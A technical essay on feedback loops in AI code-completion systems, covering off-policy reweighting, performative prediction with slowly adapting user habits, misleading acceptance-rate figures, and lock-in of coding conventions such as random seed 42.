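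In the first example, suppose a predictor assigns every long completion a 20% chance of acceptance. The predicted total for the 100 long completions would be 20 acceptances, but users accepted 25. The five extra acceptances, each counted ten times, add 0.05 to the predicted 0.20 and bring the estimate back to 0.25. The standard error falls only from 0.049 to about 0.044, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 100 long completions.

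The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the predictor or the propensities are right. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the product of their errors. If the predictor is 5 percentage points too low and the recorded propensity is 11.1% instead of the true 10%, the bias is 0.5 points, compared with 5 points for the predictor alone and 2.5 points for weighting alone.

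### Showing some suggestions at random

Reweighting cannot correct for suggestions that never appear. If a filter always hides suggestions scoring below 15%, their propensity is zero, and the formula has no events to reweight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) reports that existing methods "can fail catastrophically" in such cases. It examines three approaches: forbidding the new system from doing anything the old one never did, extrapolating rewards to the missing actions, or considering only new systems that stay close to the old one. The first and third do not show whether the hidden suggestions were any good, and extrapolation depends on the predictor being right about suggestions nobody has tested.

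A more direct solution is to show a few of the hidden suggestions at random. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from a rule which gives every case some chance of acceptance, however small, is enough in principle to find the best rule. The selection need not be random, since a system could accept every hundredth case it would otherwise reject. Suppose a filter would hide 10,000 suggestions a day and the company shows 2% of them anyway. If users would accept 10% of the hidden suggestions, the company gets 200 labels a day, and its users together see about 180 unwelcome suggestions. One day's data would put the hidden group's acceptance rate at 10%, give or take about 4 points. This seems better than switching the filter off altogether, provided the editor logs the probability of showing each suggestion.

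Reweighting is harder to apply to the text of a completion than to the choice of whether to show it. That choice has only two options, whereas there are so many possible 50-token completions that the old model may never have generated the one the new model ranks highest. Even when both models can generate the same text, the weights grow quickly with length. If the old model gave each token a probability of 0.90 and the new one gives it 0.95, the weight of a 50-token completion is $(0.95/0.90)^{50}$, or about 15. Many systems also show only the most probable completion, so every other text has a propensity of zero in that context.

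Cursor's on-policy data need no importance weights, because there is no older model to correct for. But once negative rewards have made a kind of suggestion rare enough, fresh logs, like old ones, contain almost no evidence that could lead training to bring it back, however often the company deploys a checkpoint.

### When people react differently to the new model

Reweighting corrects for what the old system chose to show. It also assumes that people will reach the same contexts as before and respond to a given suggestion in the same way. Dudík and colleagues build this in by drawing contexts and rewards from one fixed distribution. That is a reasonable approximation for most uses of the method, but not when deployment shifts the distribution. In the notation for performative value, reweighting estimates

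$$\sum_x d_{\text{old}}(x)\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,r_{\text{old}}(x,y)$$

Once people are using the new model, $d_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ replace the old terms in its value. An estimate from the log still uses the old terms, so a larger log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

In the earlier example of long and short suggestions, when the model shows long suggestions a quarter of the time, users accept 52.5% of all suggestions and 55% of the short ones. A statistically sound reweighting of that log would predict that showing only short suggestions would raise the acceptance rate to 55%, but doing so would actually lower it to 50%.

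Two deployments suggest that such shifts happen in practice. In a randomised trial with about 3,500 Kotlin programmers, JetBrains tested a trigger, a predictor that decides whether to run the model. The trigger blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated fell by only 13.8%, which implies that there were about 8% more requests. De Moor and colleagues attribute the increase to users changing how they worked with the completions, which created more occasions for completions.

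*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes the other case, a filter deployed at a research centre that used signals such as typing speed and pauses to decide whether to request a suggestion. Before the filter was introduced, users accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and users accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%. Blocking unwanted suggestions cannot explain the whole rise. At the old rate, the 2,190 requests would have led to about 403 acceptances, so even a filter that never blocked a wanted suggestion could have raised the rate only to about 28%. People may have read suggestions more carefully once fewer appeared. The study also compared two periods instead of randomising, and only nine developers used the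 tool regularly, so a change in their work may have contributed.

Duvvur and colleagues describe the opposite reaction, in which an unnecessary jump makes a programmer less likely to trust the next suggestion. Long enough live trials of whole models can capture such reactions, but reweighting an old log cannot.

### What release figures leave out

Companies usually report a new model's acceptance rate when they announce it. That rate leaves out how many suggestions people saw, and a model can raise it just by making fewer suggestions. If a company publishes the changes in both the number of suggestions and the acceptance rate, multiplying them gives the change in the number of accepted suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about 1% more suggestions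 than before. GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, each compared in a live trial with the model then in use.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
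| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Copilot's acceptance rate rose most in November, the only time accepted suggestions fell. Its smallest rise was in April, when accepted suggestions increased by far the most.

The last column assumes that the published figures are relative changes and that users of the old and new models gave them equally many opportunities to make a suggestion. The JetBrains trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because JetBrains' trigger led to 8% more opportunities. If the November model had done the same, accepted suggestions would have risen by about 3% instead of falling.

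A higher acceptance rate can be an improvement even if people accept no more suggestions than before, because they have fewer unwanted ones to read. For example, if Cursor's users had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, the new model would have cut the number they rejected by about 30%. GitHub made the May release in response to complaints about too many suggestions, and users hid suggestions 20% less often.

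Counting acceptances also ignores how much text each one contributes. In JetBrains' trials of its filter in three programming languages, the acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The trials had at most 151 users per group, and the falls could be due to chance. In a live trial of Copilot's long-distance edits, programmers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones, so a company that judged the feature by its acceptance rate might have dropped it. Yet the programmers wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions.

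GitHub now measures how many accepted characters remain in the code, as well as the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which risked favouring large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For the completion model described there, the number of retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

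## What if users change more slowly than the model?

Live trials of suggestion models often last only a week or two, but people can take much longer to adjust to a new model. They have to learn which suggestions to trust, skim or ignore, and they keep those habits when the company replaces the model. Someone who has spent months ignoring poor suggestions will probably miss some good ones after an upgrade. The first log from a new model therefore partly records habits that people formed with the old one.

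Such effects can persist after people stop using the AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) discusses an experiment in which medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI system later reproduced its bias in decisions they made without it.

### Including the past in the theory

The basic distribution map assumes that people adjust fully to each model within one round. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a transition map, which also takes account of how people were already behaving:

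$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the model people use in that round. Retraining fits the next model to $d_t$. An equilibrium is now a pair $(d_S,\theta_S)$ such that $\theta_S$ is the best fit to $d_S$, and people who already behave according to $d_S$ continue to do so while they use $\theta_S$. A model that fits the current round's data perfectly is not in equilibrium if people's habits are still changing.

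Brown and colleagues use a single sensitivity $\varepsilon$ to limit how much the new data can depend on either the old data or the model. If the loss is $L$-smooth and $\gamma$-strongly convex, retraining converges to a unique stable pair when

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{L}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

The 2020 theorem required only $\varepsilon L/\gamma<1$, which doesn't guarantee convergence when outcomes also depend on the previous round. In an example with squared loss, $L=\gamma$ and the outcome in each round is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the previous outcome. Retraining sets $\theta$ equal to $d$, so each change in the model is $2\varepsilon$ times the one before. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the 2020 condition holds, but the changes grow by 20% a round and the loop never settles. Without the memory term $\varepsilon d$, it would settle at 2.5.

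Memory makes the loop less stable here because the model's influence accumulates. If a company changed its model by one unit and then kept it in place, the data would move by $\varepsilon$ in the first round, a further $\varepsilon^2$ in the next, and $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ in total. Substituting this total for $\varepsilon$ in the 2020 condition gives exactly the new condition.

Brown and colleagues also studied delayed retraining, in which the company waits until people's behaviour has almost settled before training the next model. They simulated lending to three groups of applicants: one responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. When applicants' responses were weak or moderate, delayed retraining needed fewer training runs. Ordinary retraining always took less time overall.

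These guarantees require a fixed transition map, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a company has no clear way to check whether one exists. Farina and Perdomo avoid the assumption by extending their no-regret result to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of models.

### A slow habit

A two-variable example shows how long the adjustment can take. Let $H_t$ be the strength of people's habit of choosing phrasing A, in log-odds, and suppose all of the model's influence works through this habit. In each round the company refits the model's score $h_t$ to current behaviour, and the habit then moves a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the model:

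$$h_t = s + b\,H_t \qquad\qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + \kappa\,(h_t - H_t)$$

The stable signal $s$ and feedback strength $b$ have the same roles as before, and the fixed point is still $s/(1-b)$. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each round multiplies the distance to that point by

$$1-\kappa(1-b)$$

With $\kappa=0.01$ and $b=0.5$, the multiplier is 0.995, so the distance takes about 138 rounds to halve. Suppose $s=0.4$ and people start with no habit. The first retrained model scores 0.4, and the score eventually rises to 0.8. After 14 rounds it is only 0.427, so a test of that length would capture about 7% of the rise.

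After 14 rounds, a loop that will settle looks much like a runaway loop. With $b=0.5$, the model gives A a probability of 60.5%, which will level off at 69%. With $b=1.2$, the probability is 61.5% and will keep rising towards 100%, although users' slow habits delay the rise.

They also undermine Hardt's method of estimating $b$ from three successive models. If the company starts with a neutral model, the first three scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.402. The formula then gives $b=0.002/0.4=0.005$, which suggests almost no feedback, and predicts a limit of 0.402. Using the three scores after the neutral model's gives a ratio of 0.995 and the correct limit of 0.8, but this ratio is the multiplier $1-\kappa(1-b)$, not $b$. The predicted limit is also sensitive to small errors in the ratio, since a measured ratio of 0.99 would give a limit of 0.6.

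The loop in this example converges, but the convergence theorem of Brown and colleagues does not cover it. Each round keeps 99% of the previous round's behaviour, so their single $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 0.99, far above the limit of 0.5 for squared loss. Because the same $\varepsilon$ also bounds the model's influence, the theorem has to cover models whose influence is as strong as the habit's persistence, whereas here the model moves behaviour by only 0.005 per unit in each round.

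### Retraining every few hours or every few months

Habits presumably change with days of use, however often the company retrains. Suppose habits close 1% of their distance to the model each day, and the company fits each release to people's behaviour at the time. The table compares a loop that reinforces itself ($b=0.5$) with one in which people react strongly against the model ($b=-1.5$), perhaps because they avoid phrases that software overuses.

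| Time between releases | Share of the gap that habits close | Multiplier per release, $b=0.5$ | Days to halve the distance, $b=0.5$ | Multiplier per release, $b=-1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.08% | 0.9996 | 138 | 0.998 |
| 1 day | 1% | 0.995 | 138 | 0.975 |
| 90 days | 60% | 0.70 | 177 | −0.49 |
| 1 year | 97% | 0.51 | 379 | −1.44 |

In the self-reinforcing loop, retraining every two hours instead of every 90 days means about 1,000 times as many releases, but it shortens the time to halve the distance by only about a fifth, because the pace depends mainly on how quickly people's habits change. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, always has a model that fits current behaviour closely. The model neither overshoots nor makes large errors, but a good fit every day can hide months of drift in what people write.

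When people react against the model, long gaps between releases cause overshoot. By the time the company retrains, people's habits have moved well past the stable point, and retraining moves the model past it too. With $b=-1.5$, the loop starts to overshoot when releases are more than about 51 days apart. Beyond about 160 days, each swing is larger than the last. Frequent retraining prevents this because the company updates the model before habits have moved far. Frequent retraining would not help if people reacted at once, since $\kappa$ would then be 1 regardless of the release schedule.

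Delayed retraining is therefore not always the safer choice. With $b=-1.5$, the loop diverges under delayed retraining but settles under daily retraining. With $b=0.5$, it settles under both, but delayed retraining is slower. If the company waits each time until habits have closed 99% of the gap, removing 99% of the initial distance takes seven releases and almost nine years. Daily retraining takes over 900 releases but only two and a half years.

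*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who deliberately adapt to a classifier to get better results. Theorists usually treat the company as the leader and assume that people respond at once. The paper shows that if the company updates faster than people adapt, it becomes the follower, and that in standard learning settings this can leave both sides better off. Autocomplete users rarely try to outwit the model, but the timing works similarly. A model that retrains every two hours follows their habits, while users have time to adapt to one that stays in place for a year.

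### Estimating the long-run effect early

A company may want to know how a model will perform once people have fully adjusted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the loss at that point the long-term performative risk. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) points out that deploying a model once does not even give an unbiased estimate of this loss, because people are still adjusting.

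Their method uses changes over recent rounds to estimate two things: how much the data respond to the model within one round, and how much they carry over from the previous round. When the data have a single parameter, the long-run response is

$$\frac{\text{response to the model in one round}}{1-\text{carry-over from the previous round}}$$

In the habit example this is $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, so a unit change in the model eventually moves the habit by one unit. The method then adjusts the model to reduce long-run loss, so its target is the optimal model, not the stable one.

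For autocomplete, the estimate would be very sensitive to error. If the company measured the carry-over as 0.985 instead of 0.99, it would estimate the long-run response at 0.67. The method also needs a formula for the data's distribution and, with $d$ model parameters, at least $2d$ past rounds. Izzo and colleagues suggest that people may react to only a few summary quantities, such as a credit score, in which case the method would need far fewer rounds. For autocomplete, such a quantity might be how often the model proposes a particular library.

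### When the outside world changes too

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share $a$ of the data comes from an outside distribution $P_t$, which the model does not influence:

$$\mathcal D_t(\theta)=(1-a)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+a\,P_t$$

Lee and Zrnic prove that if $a$ is constant, a change in $P_t$ moves the stable model by at most

$$\frac{aL}{\gamma-(1-a)\varepsilon L}$$

times the earth mover's distance between $P_t$ and $P_{t+1}$. Feedback can therefore magnify outside changes. If $L=\gamma$ and a tenth of the data comes from outside, a one-unit change in $P_t$ moves the stable model by at most 0.1 without feedback, but by up to 0.53 when $\varepsilon=0.9$.

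Because the stable model may never stop moving, Lee and Zrnic add up how much worse each round's deployed model performs than that round's stable model. For ordinary retraining, this total is at most a constant times the initial distance to the stable model plus all the stable model's later movement. In their simulated credit market, a larger share for the outside population helped when that population stayed the same and hurt when it changed at random every round.

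Lee and Zrnic also compare two ways of using gradient steps. Greedy deployment releases the model after every step, while lazy deployment takes several steps between releases. The guarantee for lazy deployment is stronger when the target keeps moving, provided the company collects more data for each successive release. They do not know whether greedy deployment is worse or just harder to analyse.

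Habits that change slowly fall further behind a moving equilibrium. If $s$ rises by $\delta$ in every round of the habit example, the habit eventually trails its equilibrium by $\delta/(\kappa(1-b)^2)$. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $b=0.5$, a rise of 0.001 a day produces a gap of 0.4, as large as people's initial preference for A, even though the model would still fit each day's behaviour.

### How behaviour changes with experience

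Acceptance rates can rise over time because people learn to use suggestions, because the model improves, or because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of a product's users accept 40% of suggestions and the other half accept 20%. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises from 30% to 33% even though no one's acceptance rate has changed. Rates can also fall if people try many suggestions at first and then lose interest as the novelty fades.

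The largest published study of acceptance over time, *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), covers 934,533 Copilot users. Developers accepted about 30% of suggestions in their first three months, and the rate was still rising after six. The number of acceptances also rose with experience when developers were compared only with their own earlier use, so the rise is unlikely to be due to low-accepting users leaving. But Copilot may have improved as developers gained experience, so this comparison cannot separate learning from improvements to Copilot.

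Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied Copilot use over four weeks, which is too short to show a learning curve. Although the model stayed fixed, acceptance varied, with users in the United States accepting 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself mattered little, but people accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their usual times, which could reflect either habit or unusual tasks.

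A developer's recent acceptance rate was very useful to the predictor that Jiang and colleagues built. Habit might also explain this, but so might lasting differences in how predictable developers' code is.

Telemetry suggests that working habits can keep changing for years. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 800 users of JetBrains editors from October 2022 to October 2024. Among those who adopted the company's AI assistant, the number of characters typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 among non-users. Monthly deletions grew by 102 each month, compared with about 8. In a separate survey of 62 developers, 61.3% said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they adopted them, and 14.5% said it had fallen. The telemetry does not include acceptance rates. It also leaves out people who stopped using the assistant, because the AI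 group included only those who used it every month from April to October 2024.

The clearest recent evidence of habituation comes from code review, where people approve or reject finished changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues attribute the trend to experience rather than the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to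 separate.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also looked for habituation in code review. The trend in approval rates was close to linear, with no sudden shifts, and the language of reviewers' comments did not deteriorate. Slow adjustment by reviewers could produce such a trend over a period much shorter than the adjustment's half-life, but so could steady improvement in the agents.

In the newest data, novelty seems to explain little of the increase in output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that early adopters at Microsoft merged 29.4% more code changes in February than they would have without the agents, and 20.0% more in March and April. The decline was within sampling error. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that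 the tools have improved since then, and that the average gain in the Cursor study may have fallen as less enthusiastic users joined.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found a possible sign that habits persist after a new tool arrives. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying its new command-line version than those who did not. But among engineers who tried it, the editor users had 12% to 15% lower odds of using it regularly over the first two weeks. The researchers think these engineers may have gone back to the tool they knew.

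None of these studies measures $\kappa$. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues explain that comparing people before and after they use AI is not enough, because people also change through practice and the passage of time. An autocomplete company could instead randomly assign some users to keep an old model for several months while others receive updates, and record who stops using the product. It could then give both groups the same fixed model and measure how quickly their responses to it converge. If habits close 1% of the remaining gap each day, half of the original gap would be left after 69 days.

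## Can the loop end in different places, and can early habits lock in?

Slow habits make a loop take longer to reach its fixed point, but in the examples so far they did not move that point. Most of those examples had straight-line responses, where each extra unit in the model's score changes behaviour by the same amount. A straight-line response gives at most one fixed point, unless the model merely reproduces its own data. A curved response can give several, and where the loop ends then depends on where it starts.

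### An S-shaped response

Suppose programmers can name variables by convention A or convention B, and 60% of those who choose unaided use A. In each round, a share $\lambda$ of new code follows the editor's suggestion, and programmers choose for themselves in the rest. The company retrains the model on all the new code, so if a share $q$ of that code uses A, the next model gives A a probability of $q$.

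If the editor suggests A with exactly that probability, the loop settles at 60% for any $\lambda$ below 1, as in Hardt's mixture of fresh and model-generated text. But software often sharpens a model's probabilities before sampling from them. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results, so the editor suggests A with probability

$$g(q)=\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

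A 60% share becomes a 69% chance of being suggested, and a 40% share becomes 31%. A graph of $g$ is S-shaped, flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. The next share of A is

$$q_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\cdot 0.6+\lambda\,g(q_t)$$

| $\lambda$ | Fixed point | Slope there | Loops that start nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.14 | approach it |
| 0.9 | 49% | 1.80 | move away |
| 0.9 | 96% | 0.08 | approach it |
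| 0.4 | 70% | 0.51 | approach it |

The slope is the change in the next share per unit change in the current one. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by the slope, so the loop returns to the point if the slope is below 1 and moves away if it is above 1. At $\lambda=0.9$, the middle point is therefore a tipping point. Starts below it lead to 6% and starts above it lead to 96%. The set of starts that lead to a point is called its basin. Most people prefer A, but if it starts slightly behind, at 45%, it falls to 42%, 37%, 29%, 19% and then 11%, on its way to 6%. From 55%, it rises to 60%, 68%, 80%, 91% and then 95%.

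All three points at $\lambda=0.9$ are performatively stable, including the tipping point, because the definition does not require the loop to return to a point after a disturbance. Near the tipping point, chance can decide where the loop ends. A proportion estimated from 1,000 logged choices has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points there, so two companies with identical users and identical first models could end up at opposite extremes.

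The slope is steepest at $q=50\%$, where it equals $2\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.4$ the slope never exceeds 0.8, so every starting value of $q$ leads to 70%. The two lower fixed points appear only once $\lambda$ passes about 0.67. But if the editor always shows the more likely convention, A can get stuck in the minority once $\lambda$ passes one sixth, because programmers who choose A unaided then produce less than half of all code.

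A company can undo this kind of lock-in. Suppose A is stuck at 6% and the company hides enough suggestions to lower $\lambda$ to 0.6. After ten rounds A reaches 53%, which is past the tipping point. The company can then restore $\lambda$ to 0.9, and A will keep rising to 96%.

### Selection by users with fixed preferences

Users can also sharpen a model's probabilities, by choosing among its suggestions. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study image generators that offer several pictures and let the user keep one. A phone keyboard with three candidate words works similarly. In their analysis, the model generates $K$ candidates, and the user picks candidate $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the user's reward for it. The company trains the next model on the picks.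 When $K$ is large,

$$p_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This has the same form as imitation of accepted ghost text, with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the acceptance probability. Each round, the log-odds between two items change by the difference in their rewards. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and A starts at 10%, A overtakes B in the fifth round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that for any $K \ge 2$, the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r(x)}$. The model converges to producing only the items with the highest reward among those the first model could produce. Unlike in the S-curve example, the best item takes over even if its initial share is small. The starting point matters only if the first model could never produce that item, or if several items tie for best, in which case they keep their original proportions. In an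 autocomplete loop, the item with the highest reward could be a short completion that people rarely bother to reject.

Adding real data to every round prevents this collapse. If the picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training set (a third for a keyboard with three candidates), the model stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real data.

In one test, the researchers retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes. The classes also became increasingly unequal when the reward was the classifier's confidence in its chosen class, because it was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real pictures kept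 the classes roughly equal while the average reward still rose for a time.

### Selection by users whose preferences follow the model

Wei and colleagues keep this selection process but let preferences change. They describe each item by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how formal or technical a text is, scaled to length 1. A second list, $w_t$, holds the users' current preferences. An item's reward is the inner product $\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle$, which is high when its features match what users like. Users pick a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\tau\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle}$, so a larger $\tau$ makes them choose the highest reward more consistently. After retraining, preferences move a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

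$$w_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\,w_t+\kappa\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

As before, suppose A starts at 10% of the model's output and its reward is 0.5 higher than B's. Also suppose that $\tau=1$, A and B have no features in common, and users see many candidates. If preferences are fixed, A wins. With $\kappa=0.1$, A rises at first, but users mostly see B, so their preference for A fades. A peaks at 39% in the ninth round, by which time users have started to prefer B, and then declines until it disappears.

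Wei and colleagues prove that if the company trains only on users' picks, every item has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that item. If the model produces only B, for example, users have nothing else to pick, their preferences eventually match B's features, and retraining returns the same model. If no other item has the same features, the equilibrium also attracts nearby starting points, because every other item has a lower reward and loses share geometrically. If two items have identical features, selection favors neither, so a mixture of the two can persist.

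Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", meaning that an item with a large enough initial advantage takes over. Their proof applies only when that advantage is very large. For items with no features in common, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of the output, even with many candidates, and users' preferences must already be close to its features. The proof does not establish which item would win from a more even start. As the example of A and B shows, the item users initially prefer can lose to one the model produces more often.

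Fixed reference data can remove the multiple equilibria. Let $\lambda$ again be the share of the training set that comes from the loop, here users' picks, with the rest drawn from a reference distribution that never changes. The loop has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from every start, if

$$\lambda\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

$L_p$ and $L_w$ limit how much a change in the model or in preferences can alter the picks. The condition is far stricter than necessary. At $\tau=0$, users pick at random and any positive share of reference data is enough, but the condition requires more than five sixths. At $\tau=5$, the value in the experiments, it requires $\lambda$ below about $10^{-10}$. For two items with no shared features, many candidates and an evenly split reference set, a direct calculation gives a single equilibrium whenever $\lambda$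 is at most $1/(1+\tau/2)$, which is 29% at $\tau=5$.

### The image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, their main image generator made 10,000 pictures and simulated users kept 5,000. When training used only the kept pictures, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% if users initially preferred them, and cats took over if users initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, the output stayed close to an even mix under either preference. A second type of generator concentrated more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% aeroplanes after ten rounds in three runs.

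For text, they retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories about four topics. When the starting preference was for sport, sport made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. When it was for science and technology, that topic took over in a similar way. The results were less regular than for images, and GPT-2 did not produce an even mix of topics even when trained only on evenly balanced reference data.

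These experiments clearly show selection concentrating a model's output, but they are a weaker test of changing preferences. In the main runs $\kappa$ was 0.01, so after 20 rounds users still retained 82% of their initial preferences. Ferbach and colleagues' theory would predict the same takeovers for users who only differ in taste. An extra run with $\kappa=0.3$ is more relevant. Preferences moved quickly towards the model's initially even mix, which weakened selection at first. But as aeroplanes became more common in the output, preferences shifted back towards them, and the output still concentrated.

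Wei and colleagues also developed a method for finding the cheapest reference data that keeps selected items from disappearing. With a target of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and lorries, it produced a training set of 67% picks and 33% reference data. After 20 rounds, all four classes were above the target. An 80% share of evenly mixed reference data also met the target, but the method's choice cost about two thirds as much. However, its reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, because those classes had not been selected for protection. In the text experiment, the method raised world news to 14%, just short of its 15% target. A company could use a similar method to keep an uncommon library among its suggestions, if it knew in advance which libraries to protect.

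### When the stable signal moves

Hardt reaches a more reassuring conclusion about loops of this kind because he assumes a stable signal that no model can change. The reference data serve the same purpose in Wei and colleagues' theory. In both theories, this component can make the loop end in the same place wherever it starts, if the component is large enough relative to the feedback or, in Hardt's case, if the company uses a suitable penalty.

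That component can change over time without causing lock-in, as long as the model doesn't cause the change. Hardt proves that if feedback stays below the convergence limit, two different starting models exposed to the same changing signal become more alike every round. If the signal settles, the loop settles too, and if the signal repeats with the seasons, the loop eventually follows the same cycle whichever model it starts from. But if the model changes the signal, two starting models will produce two different signals, and the proof no longer applies.

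Suppose users' own preferences drift slowly towards the model's score:

$$h_{t+1}=s_t+b\,h_t\qquad\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t+\kappa\,(h_t-s_t)$$

At a fixed point, the second equation requires $s=h$, so the first requires $bh=0$. With any feedback, the only fixed point is therefore a neutral model with neutral users. If $b$ is positive, that point is unstable however small $\kappa$ is. With $b=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.01$, any initial leaning eventually doubles about every 72 rounds. With a constant signal of 0.4, the same loop would have settled at 0.8.

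Over a few rounds the two cases look almost identical, so a company could easily mistake slowly drifting preferences for a stable signal. In practice, some preferences probably drift while others stay fixed. A programmer may come to like whichever naming convention the editor suggests, but will not come to like code that fails its tests.

### Path dependence in economics

Economists debated this kind of lock-in long before autocomplete. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argued that the standard keyboard layout owed its dominance to early events. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David thought a later rival, the Dvorak layout, was faster but could not displace QWERTY.

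W. Brian Arthur gave the general argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One group prefers A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a person's favourite is worth 5 extra points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once B is more than 50 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and A gains no more users. Random arrivals will eventually give one technology such a lead, but nobody can predict which.

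Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. The favourable tests had serious flaws, and a more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They also argued that if a better standard offered large gains, someone would have reason to pay for the switch. An early standard's survival therefore does not prove that it is worse than the alternatives.

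Autocomplete has its own source of increasing returns, since more code in a language or library gives the model more examples, which improve its suggestions and attract more users to that language or library. The objection also partly applies here, because one company can change a default for all its users at once, which no typewriter maker could do. But the company would first have to find out that another option was better, and a log from the 6% end of the S-curve contains few examples of that option.

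### Evidence from code and conversation

If early habits lock in, similar groups that start with different defaults should end up with different habits, whereas if people are converging on a better option, the groups should end up with the same ones. Published studies mostly follow a single population, so their data don't allow that comparison. The clearest cases of lock-in are choices where no option is better than another.

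Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a habit spreading among 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Programmers often set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, and generally regard its value as arbitrary. Many use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026. 42 is unlikely to have spread because it is a better seed. For the same contestant and competition, a program whose comments looked entirely AI-written was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than one whose comments looked entirely human-written.

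This is good evidence that AI tools can magnify an accidental lead, but 42 was already popular before they spread. The data are not enough to tell whether another number would have won from a different start, or how much of the rise came from autocomplete rather than chatbots and agents. Variable names and routines for loading and plotting data also became more alike, but contestants' choice of machine learning algorithms did not. Burtch suggests that people specify the algorithm themselves and leave the details to the AI. If so, autocomplete would be most likely to lock in the choices users care least about.

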